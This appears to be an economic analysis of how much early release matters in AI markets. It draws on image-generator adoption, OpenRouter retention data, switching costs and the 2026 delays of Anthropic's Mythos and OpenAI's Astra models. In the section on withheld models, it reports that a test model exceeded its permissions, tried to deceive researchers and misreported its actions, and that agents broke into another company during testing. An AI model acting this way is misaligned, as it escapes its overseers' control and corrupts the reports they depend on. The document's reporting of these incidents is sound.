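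Google added its image model, Nano Banana, to Gemini on 26 August, five months after OpenAI. 9to5Google (2025) reported that within about nine days, people had edited more than 200 million images with it, and over 10 million of its users were new to the Gemini app. Google (2025) counted more than 500 million images by 12 September, and Marini (2025) reported over 5 billion by 2 October. The increase averages about 225 million images a day over those three weeks, more than twice the daily average for ChatGPT's image generator in its first week.

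Some of this was a passing fashion. According to Briefly's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, said a craze for turning oneself into a toy figurine began with an influencer in Thailand and spread to Vietnam and Indonesia. PYMNTS's *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users* reported that Gemini was generating more than 150 million images a day by August 2026. If Google counted images the same way each time, the daily number had fallen by up to a third from the height of the craze, even though Gemini had since gained several hundred million users.

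Google's success in 2025 suggests that keeping Imagen closed in 2022 did not shut the company out of the market, but it does not show what Google lost during those three years, when Midjourney and others had paying customers.

### How these markets differ from chatbots

An image generator stores little that its users would miss if they switched, unlike a chatbot, whose memory can give people a reason to stay. Users can usually save their old pictures and type the same descriptions into another tool. They can lose some skill by switching, because each generator responds differently to the wording of a request. Michigan Public reported that the art curator Guy Parsons wrote an 81-page guide to describing images for DALL-E 2. Most people who want something simple, such as a cartoon of their dog, do not need a guide like that.

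Stable Diffusion is an important exception. Because its developers published the model, users could adapt it to particular styles and subjects and share their versions. By August 2023, tens of thousands of these versions were available, and people had downloaded models from one site, Civitai, almost 214 million times. Each new version made Stable Diffusion more useful to other people, which is a form of increasing returns. An artist who depended on several of these versions would lose them by moving to DALL-E. A delay may therefore hurt a developer's market position more if a rival uses the time to release a model that others can build on.

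People can also compare pictures more easily than chatbot answers. Checking an answer may require knowledge that the user lacks, but anyone can enter the same description into two image generators and choose the picture they prefer. The website LMArena ranks models by asking people to vote between images without knowing which model made each one. In September 2025 Nano Banana led its image-editing list by 171 points, according to The Technology Express' *Nano Banana Brings 10M New Users and 200M Edits to Gemini App*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of that size means people would prefer its image to the second-placed model's about 73 percent of the time. A latecomer whose images are visibly better can win users quickly.

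A large company can recover from a late release by adding its image generator to a product that people already use, which a start-up with only one product cannot do. Adobe introduced Firefly almost a year after OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2, then built it into Photoshop, its photo editor, in May 2023. Three months after its launch, Firefly had generated a billion images, more than Everypixel Journal estimates DALL-E 2 generated over its whole existence.

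## What developers' usage records show about early windows

OpenRouter, a company that gives programmers a single API for hundreds of AI models from competing developers, logs which account used which model each day. These records show whether a model kept its early users or replaced them with new ones. Most of the market figures for chatbots and image generators are totals, which do not show this. Programmers on OpenRouter can try another model with a small change to their software, so researchers can see how customers choose between earlier and later models when leaving is easy.

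OpenRouter is a small but not trivial part of that market. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that it handles about 2 percent of the tokens that AI models process worldwide. In autumn 2025 its daily volume was about an eighth that of OpenAI's own API, according to figures in a16z's *State of AI*.

### How quickly a new model finds its users

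OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes per day. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected these figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025 and examined usage around three releases: Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, its more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works only if nothing else, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, disturbed the market at the same time, and Fradkin presents the results as descriptive.

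Use of each new model jumped immediately, settled within a few weeks, and then grew more slowly, in line with OpenRouter as a whole. This was true even of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had not previously been known for the most capable models. Developers evidently notice a good model quickly, whoever makes it, so a delayed model should not need years to attract users.

The releases differed in where their users came from. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did not visibly change. Use of the two Gemini models grew without an obvious drop in use of any competitor's models, so they seem to have attracted new use. The evidence is weakest for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google first offered it free and limited how much each developer could use it.

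Three releases in three months are too few to be sure that this pattern is general. If it is, a company with an established model loses little by delaying its next one for a few weeks, because competitors' releases mostly do not take its existing users. A company with no users loses more, because it misses the new usage that begins while it waits.

Fradkin also noticed that developers stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a programming test (72.9 percent, compared with 60.4). Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or programming tools may have worked better with it. Developers may also have stayed because they were used to it, which is the only one of these explanations that would be a benefit of having come first.

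### The users who stayed

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenRouter's internal records, which cover more than 100 trillion tokens. The researchers could see when each account used each model, but not what people wrote. They grouped each model's users by the month in which they started using it and counted how many were active in each later month. A user who skips a month and then returns counts as active again, so a group's retention can rise as well as fall.

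Most groups shrank quickly. For a few models, however, one early group stayed much longer than those that followed.

| Model | Group that stayed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | July 2024, at launch | This group lasted, and all later groups left quickly |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | About 40% were still active in month 5, far more than in later groups |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | About 40% were still active in month 5, far more than in later groups |
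| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | Every group left at a similarly high rate |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | None | Every group left at a similarly high rate |
| DeepSeek's R1 and V3 | None that was stable | Some users left and came back two or three months after starting |

Aubakirova and colleagues explain this with the story of Cinderella's slipper. At any time, some developers have a task that no model can do well enough at a price they can afford. They try each new model until one works, then build their software around it and have little reason to look further. Developers who adopt that model later have easier tasks or more models to choose from, so they are less likely to stay with it. On this account, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were good enough for many tasks but were not the first to make any valuable task possible.

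Fradkin found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users remarkably quickly in February 2025 and soon passed every model he compared it with, but the groups of users it attracted did not stay. A fast start is therefore poor evidence of a lasting position, which fits what happened to DeepSeek's chatbot and the Sora app.

Here, "first" means first to solve a particular problem. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out years after the first commercial models but still gained loyal users because they could do something new. If this explanation is right, a developer that releases late loses these users only if a competitor solves the same problem during the delay.

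Early users may have stayed longer for other reasons. People who try a model in its first weeks may be more serious developers, who would have stayed with any good product whenever they found it. Later groups also had less time before something better came out. Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to gain users at the end of September 2025, about four months after the May group started using Claude 4 Sonnet but only about one month after an August group did. The records also count people by model, so someone who switched from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet left the group but remained Anthropic's customer. Fradkin observed this kind of switch between two earlier Claude models.

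The June group for Gemini 2.5 Pro also counts against the idea that a model can win loyal users only at the moment of release. Developers could already use a limited version in late March, so the loyal group formed two or three months after the model first appeared. OpenRouter may have counted the earlier versions separately, or developers may not have wanted to build on a version with usage limits. In either case, the date that mattered was when developers could rely on the model, which was later than the first announcement.

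Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They recommend that investors look for loyal groups of early users, which they say may be the best way to predict which models will last. OpenRouter profits when companies believe they need many models, so its claim that mixtures of models will prevail deserves more suspicion than its finding that some users stick to one.

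### Trying several models, relying on one

Multi-homing looks almost universal in some of these studies and rare in others. Fradkin found it in all four popular apps he examined, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters. In both programming apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. Borri and colleagues found that the average OpenRouter account uses more than five models and that 70 percent of accounts use models from at least two companies. But Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues concluded in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, although a growing share use several. The researchers think firms are experimenting with other models rather than depending on them.

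These results are compatible because they measure different things. If 60 of an app's 100 users always choose Claude and the other 40 always choose Gemini, the app uses two models but each user uses only one. Borri and colleagues' data also run from January 2024 to April 2026, so an account that used only OpenAI's models in the first year and only Anthropic's in the second would have used two companies' models, though never at the same time. A count covering a single month would show much less multi-homing.

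Even within one month, an app can use a model without depending on it. In April 2026, CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* analysed 30 apps on OpenRouter. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus appeared in 27 of them, more than any other model, but Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for the largest share of spending, about a third.

Developers will probably try a model that is released late, even if they already have one they like. But the trial brings the company little money unless the new model is clearly better or cheaper for the work those developers do most.

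It is uncertain how much a lower price would help. Aubakirova and colleagues compared many models and found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent in the short run. The first comparison probably understates the effect of price because cheaper models are often worse, which reduces their use.

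### What it costs to move

A company can easily send its requests to a different model, but it may not get equally good results. Companies write prompts (instructions to a model) by trial and error, and wording that works with one model may fail with another. Taboga's list of switching costs that protect established AI companies includes collections of prompts and in-house tests designed around one model's behaviour, as well as the permissions and connections that a company sets up so that a programming tool can work on its software. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a company may also have to rebuild part of a product that depends on a model's special features or on a version trained further with the company's own data. Software that sits between the product and the models can reduce this work by letting the product use different models in the same way.

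Competitors also try to make switching easier. OpenAI's programming tool Codex can find a user's saved sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code, convert them to its own format and offer to translate the settings, as *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes. Such tools transfer records and preferences, but a company that switches still has to check that its old instructions work.

Researchers have measured stored context more directly than any other part of the cost of switching providers. In a long conversation, software sends the whole history to the model again with every new question. Providers keep a temporary copy, called a cache, and charge much less for text they have already processed. A new provider has no cached copy, so it charges full price the first time it processes the history.

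Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent identical histories of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and an Alibaba model that did not, repeating each comparison 20 times. Processing the shortest history cost 13.25 times as much with Alibaba's model as with DeepSeek's, and processing the longest cost 26.29 times as much.

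These percentages are a less serious barrier than they sound, because they mostly reflect how cheap cached text is. When DeepSeek also had to read the history from scratch, Alibaba was 44 to 47 percent cheaper. The customer also pays the full price only once, because the new provider then has its own copy. At the prices Lu and colleagues give, the first reading of the longest history costs about three US cents. With a more expensive model such as Claude Fable 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, it would cost about $2. Moving a million such conversations would then cost a company about $2 million, but it could avoid this by starting new conversations with the new provider and letting the old ones finish where they are.

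Speed was a larger problem than money in the experiment. With the longest history, Alibaba's model took 71 seconds to begin its first answer and 41 seconds once the text was cached, while DeepSeek's took 1.5 seconds with the text cached. Most of that gap comes from differences between the two services, so moving to another provider might not cause the same delay. The experiment covered only two providers and did not test whether the answers were equally good after the move.

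Testing and rewriting instructions therefore probably take more work than moving the stored text. Companies will still switch if they save enough money. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### The market leader's shrinking share

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, almost three years before Anthropic offered Claude to businesses. OpenAI's head start among developers was several times as long as ChatGPT's among consumers. If a head start were enough to hold this market, OpenAI should have kept its lead.

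*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. By Du's figures, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is equivalent to going from about 2.2 equal companies to about 4.8.

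OpenAI accounts for the whole fall in the index. Its share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, cutting its contribution from 4,225 to 1,156 points, while the other companies' contribution rose from 333 to 930 points as some of them became large. Assuming OpenAI would have had a quarter of the market without its head start, its excess share fell from 40 percentage points to 9 in three years, a half-life of about 17 months. That is close to the 16 months calculated earlier for ChatGPT's web visits with an assumed share of one third.

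Du's three main datasets record models and prices rather than sales, so the market shares are less certain than the prices. Menlo Ventures estimates in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) show a similar pattern. OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on language models fell from 50 to 27 percent between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures also need some caution.

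On OpenRouter, the change came later and faster. Taboga estimates that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together had 64 percent of tokens in January 2025 and 62 percent a year later. By July 2026 they had only 23 percent, not counting the open-weight models that some of them publish. Their token volume still grew almost fortyfold over the full 18 months, because OpenRouter's total volume grew more than a hundredfold.

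Counting tokens makes the four companies' loss look worse than it was. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23. At those prices, if companies selling closed models handled 23 percent of the tokens and open-weight models handled the rest, those companies would still collect about 71 percent of the money. Much of the new volume was cheap work that might never have gone to an expensive model.

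Some leads in particular tasks lasted longer. Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the money spent on programming on OpenRouter for most of the period from May to November 2025. OpenAI received about 2 percent in July and about 8 percent by November. Some of OpenAI's programming customers presumably bought from it directly, but its three extra years in the business did not give it a large share of programming spending on OpenRouter.

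DeepSeek's lead among open-weight models was shorter. Its V3 and R1 together handled over half of all open-weight tokens until about mid-2025, but by late that year no open-weight model had more than a quarter. DeepSeek was still the largest supplier of such models over the whole year, which Aubakirova and colleagues credit to its frequent new releases.

### A delay of one month or six

A rough calculation shows how much the length of a delay might matter. Suppose that 1,000 developers a month arrive with a task that only one available model can do, while a second company holds back an equally good model. Suppose also that every group of users leaves the first model as slowly as the loyal groups did, with 40 percent remaining after five months. That is a loss of about 17 percent a month.

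After a one-month delay, the second company faces a competitor with 1,000 users, of whom 400 remain five months later. After a six-month delay, the competitor has about 4,000 users, of whom about 1,600 remain five months later. A delay six times as long gives the competitor only about four times as many users, because many of the earliest ones have left by then. If the number of new developers grew by 30 percent a month, as OpenRouter's token volume did between January 2025 and July 2026, the competitor would have about 9,600 users after six months. That growth rate is probably too high, since some of the extra tokens came from existing customers increasing their use.

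If only the first group of users is loyal, as with GPT-4o mini, the competitor wins most of its lasting users in the first month. Over the next five months, the second company loses sales, but its long-term loss grows little. If no competitor's model can do the task during the delay, the second company can still win the loyal group when it releases.

A six-month delay carries the additional risk that the model will no longer be among the best when it comes out. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude 4 Sonnet in May, then replaced Claude 4 Sonnet around the end of September. A six-month delay would have lasted through at least one of these upgrades. The delayed model might then attract only users who don't stay, like Gemini 2.0 Flash. The developer can avoid this by continuing to work during the delay and releasing a newer model instead, but the newer model may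 need its own safety tests.

Developers on OpenRouter who delay a release by one month seem to lose mainly a month of sales, plus some users who would have stayed for several months longer. Those who delay by six months can lose a whole generation of loyal users, though even that loss appears temporary, because each major improvement gives late companies another chance to win them.

### How typical OpenRouter's customers are

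OpenRouter users have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they probably switch more easily than most people. They include many programmers and many people who use AI for role-playing, and Borri and colleagues think the data overrepresent sophisticated users. The records also exclude people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Leads should therefore last longer elsewhere than in these records.

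For revenue, the most important comparison is with large companies. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 81 percent of those surveyed in January 2026 were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68 percent in mid-2025. Yet the three leading AI companies received 88 to 89 percent of large companies' spending on language models. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal responsibility. A bank may take months to approve a late model that passes a programmer's test in an afternoon. Approval also slows the early company's sales, so a short delay might do less harm among these customers at first, but a lost contract would take longer to win back.

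Estimates of how many consumers use more than one chatbot depend heavily on the sample. Of 170 chatbot users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 percent used two or more. That sample was unusually interested in technology, and Apptopia's app data suggest that only about one AI user in five had more than one chatbot app. Among the 45 Claude users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more chatbots tended to be less satisfied with Claude. Some of them may have been looking for a replacement, much as firms on OpenRouter try several models before relying on one.

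## Models delayed or withheld in 2026

In 2022 Google and Anthropic held back their first chatbots. The developers that delayed models in 2026, by contrast, already had customers, who could keep using an older model while they waited. OpenRouter's records suggest that such a developer loses little by delaying a release for a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI held back three models between April and September. The first results are now available, but they are detailed only for Anthropic.

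### The three models

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. They could help attackers break into computer systems, so in April it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive use. On 9 June it released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei explained the limited release in an October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone at once would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

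The wait lasted about two months counted from April, or 14 to 18 weeks counted from February, though some of that longer period was presumably ordinary preparation. Anthropic kept selling its other Claude models in the meantime, and Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, on 8 April. Amodei was defending his company's record when he described the sacrifice. Mowshowitz agrees that such decisions hurt Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision.

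OpenAI's hold on GPT-6 Astra was shorter. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. It stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also paused some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began offering Astra to selected organizations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got access to the model's full hacking abilities.

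The hold on Astra lasted 27 days, though it is unclear how much it delayed the public release. In those weeks xAI released Grok 4.6 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned users that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. But that week Anthropic promised that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 percent less often than before. Cautious safeguards can therefore drive customers away even after a release, and Amodei complained that competitors advertise their looser rules on biology to win business from Anthropic.

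OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. In OpenAI's tests, however, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that the model had improved in some ways, such as shirking less, but did not reliably stay within its permissions or accurately report what it had done. OpenAI gave no new date, so the model may never be released.

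The cancellation didn't take away any product that people outside OpenAI were using. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, as well as GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI had released the week before. Meanwhile, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the cancellation, and in October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it considers as good as ChatGPT and Claude at coding, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*.

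### Anthropic's revenue during and after the delay

Anthropic's run rate kept rising while it withheld Mythos. It went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The table shows booked revenue. It is based on the amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and on growth rates from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. The figure for late 2025 and the added revenue are calculated from these sources.

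| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Added revenue | Who could buy a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | About $2.0 billion | – | – | Nobody |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion | Nobody |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | Selected partners, then everyone from 9 June |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | Everyone |

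Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the quarter when most customers could not buy its best model, and growth slowed in the first full quarter when they could. Sales did not collapse during the delay, but Anthropic might have grown faster still with Mythos on sale. Second-quarter revenue also beat the $10.9 billion that Anthropic had forecast to investors. But Anthropic was already withholding Mythos when it made that forecast, so beating it is no evidence that the delay had no effect on revenue.

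### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's growth rate fell partly because the company started the third quarter from a larger base. If it had added another $6.8 billion, as it did in the second quarter, its growth rate would still have fallen from 144 to 59 percent. The larger base does not explain why added revenue fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, or why the business did not keep compounding as investors had hoped.

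Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mostly to the products. In his view, people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, customers had trouble with Anthropic's data retention for Fable, and Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. Astra can account for only a little of the slowdown, because OpenAI began offering it on 3 September, less than four weeks before the quarter ended.

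Competition had increased before that. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80 percent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Cheap open-weight models increased their share of the text processed on Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, from 13 percent in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so it had lost a much larger share of the volume than of the revenue, as the leading American companies did on OpenRouter.

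Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, had made more use of their own AI tools. Changes like this can quickly affect Anthropic's revenue. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that two customers, neither with a long-term contract, supplied nearly a quarter of that revenue in 2025.

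In the third quarter, Anthropic deliberately gave up some revenue by sharply cutting back distillation, in which other developers pay for large numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models on. It did so partly for safety and national security. Distillation had brought in 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Even if it made up 7 percent of second-quarter revenue and then stopped entirely, the rest of the business grew by only 58 percent. Anthropic's 20 percent price cut on Claude Opus in September matters less, because it would have lowered the quarter's Opus revenue by at most 7 percent if customers had bought no more of it.

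*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or give up purchases. Some customers may have done so, but this fits poorly with the timing, since the dispute began in February, just before Anthropic's fastest growth.

The Mythos delay could also have contributed, with a lag. If Anthropic had released a Mythos-class model to everyone in April, it would have been on sale for four or five months before Astra appeared, whereas Fable 5 was on sale for less than three. Companies choosing a supplier over the summer therefore had less time to settle on Claude before OpenAI had a strong alternative. This would explain a slowdown from September, but Anthropic's growth apparently slowed earlier. Its run rate grew by about 17 percent a month between late May and the end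 of July, when it reached $65 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about $74 billion based on the third-quarter results. If that figure is for the end of September, growth fell to about 7 percent a month in August and September, so it had probably slowed before many customers could use Astra.

### What a few weeks of data can show

The slowdown may already be over. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that the investor Gavin Baker, who is enthusiastic about Anthropic, said its growth had accelerated in October. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* noted that the amended prospectus gives no revenue for October. An attendee at Anthropic's investor meeting told Reuters that the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by year's end. Reaching that from $74 billion would require growth of about 14 percent a month,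 twice the rate in late summer.

Even strong fourth-quarter results would not show how much the Mythos delay cost Anthropic. Only one company's accounts cover the period, several prices changed within months of each other, and nobody can observe the sales Anthropic would have made in April and May without the delay. Customers did not leave in large numbers, which would have been noticeable within a few months. It is too soon to detect smaller losses, such as a bank signing a two-year contract with a competitor because Mythos was unavailable.

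OpenAI's results are even harder to interpret. The company publishes no accounts, and in October some reports put its annualized revenue at $70 billion before the *Financial Times* reported that it was closer to $50 billion. That $20 billion gap is probably far larger than the effect of one missing upgrade. ChatGPT's share of web visits barely moved in October, but the loss of a model that few consumers had heard of was unlikely to change it so soon.

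### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability score for each model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top score changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A missed release therefore hurts a developer's rank less than it would in a slower industry. Whoever takes first place will probably lose it within a couple of months, and the late developer can compete for it again with its next model. A company whose software runs on Claude also has little reason to spend weeks rebuilding it for a rival model that may be second-best by the time the work is done.

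For the delayed model itself, seven weeks is very little time. Half of the models that reached the top lost their place within about seven weeks, so a developer that holds back a new leader for that long has only an even chance of releasing it while it is still the best. If rivals are equally likely to overtake it in any week and do not change their plans because of the delay, the chance that it is still in the lead after *d* weeks is

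(1/2)^(*d*/7)

The figure is 67 percent after four weeks, about the length of the hold on Astra, and only about 20 percent after 16 weeks, roughly the time from the first Mythos models to Fable 5. A developer can therefore remain among the leaders but miss an entire period in first place. Anthropic seems to have been luckier with Mythos, since Amodei says the company lost only part of its lead.

Delaying a release can be expensive because new models earn most of the money. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude had increased its sales, and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter. A three-month delay would take up half of those six months if the next model still came out on time. The loss would be less than half of the revenue, though, because many buyers are existing customers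 who would pay for the previous Claude while they waited.

Cheaper open-weight models limit how long a developer can delay a release without losing market position. TechCentral.ie cites Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. One open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. After a four-month delay, customers might already be able to download a similar model. Withholding a model does offer some protection, because competitors cannot train on its answers until they can use it.

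### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer's willingness to wait depends on how much it expects to lose. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could no longer keep its models safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

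Kaplan also argued that the world is no safer if one company stops while the others continue. That argument holds whether or not the company can later recover. The exception for a company without a lead fits better with a fear of lasting loss. If a pause cost only the sales missed during it, a close rival would be a reason to shorten the pause rather than rule it out.

The 2026 release delays cannot show whether that fear is justified, because pausing development is a bigger step than delaying a release. While Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, its own staff could still use the model in research. According to Nolan, Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A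 company that stopped training new models might fall behind in that process, and the gap could then widen by itself. OpenAI paused some training in August, but only for two weeks, which is too short to test this.

In October Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with looser safety rules, and that the differences between advanced models might narrow, TechCentral.ie reported. Anthropic's spending makes delaying a release harder. Many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, while customers mostly pay for what they use, NDTV Profit reported. About $69.8 billion of its spending commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. But it held $146.6 billion in cash and similar assets, enough to pay these bills through a months-long pause.

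Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Its directors could therefore legally defend delaying a model even if the delay cost the company money, but the duty does not require them to delay.

Amodei's answer to competition is for everyone to slow down together. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Altman and Musk supported the call. In June, Anthropic had already suggested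 a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

A joint slowdown would solve the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei described in 2024, but the agreement would have to include the makers of open-weight models. They are only about four months behind, so they could catch up long before a slowdown of a year or two ended. A joint slowdown would also tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, which benefits the leaders.

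Critics doubt that Anthropic would put caution ahead of its commercial interests when it mattered. Some accuse it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that AI's abilities could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Tech Trenches finds Kaplan's logic sound and therefore worrying, since the most safety-minded company in the industry dropped its firmest commitment as soon as it became a disadvantage.

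Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Amodei answered in October, listed the dropped pledge among Anthropic's failings, along with the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that Anthropic has far more influence on how others behave when it is at the frontier, and that its costly decisions of the past year, including the Mythos delay, outweigh Calvin's list. On that view, losing first place harms safety as well as business, so almost any delay by one company alone looks like a mistake. But if first place changes hands every couple of months, most leading developers spend much of their time in second place or lower. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by delaying Mythos but stayed in the leading group.

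Amodei went further when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. He promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not make this promise conditional on what rivals do. But it is only a chief executive's statement, and Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise even though that was part of a published policy. The company can afford to keep its word for longer than before, since it expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the share sale, enough to cover more than a year of the payments it owes its suppliers.
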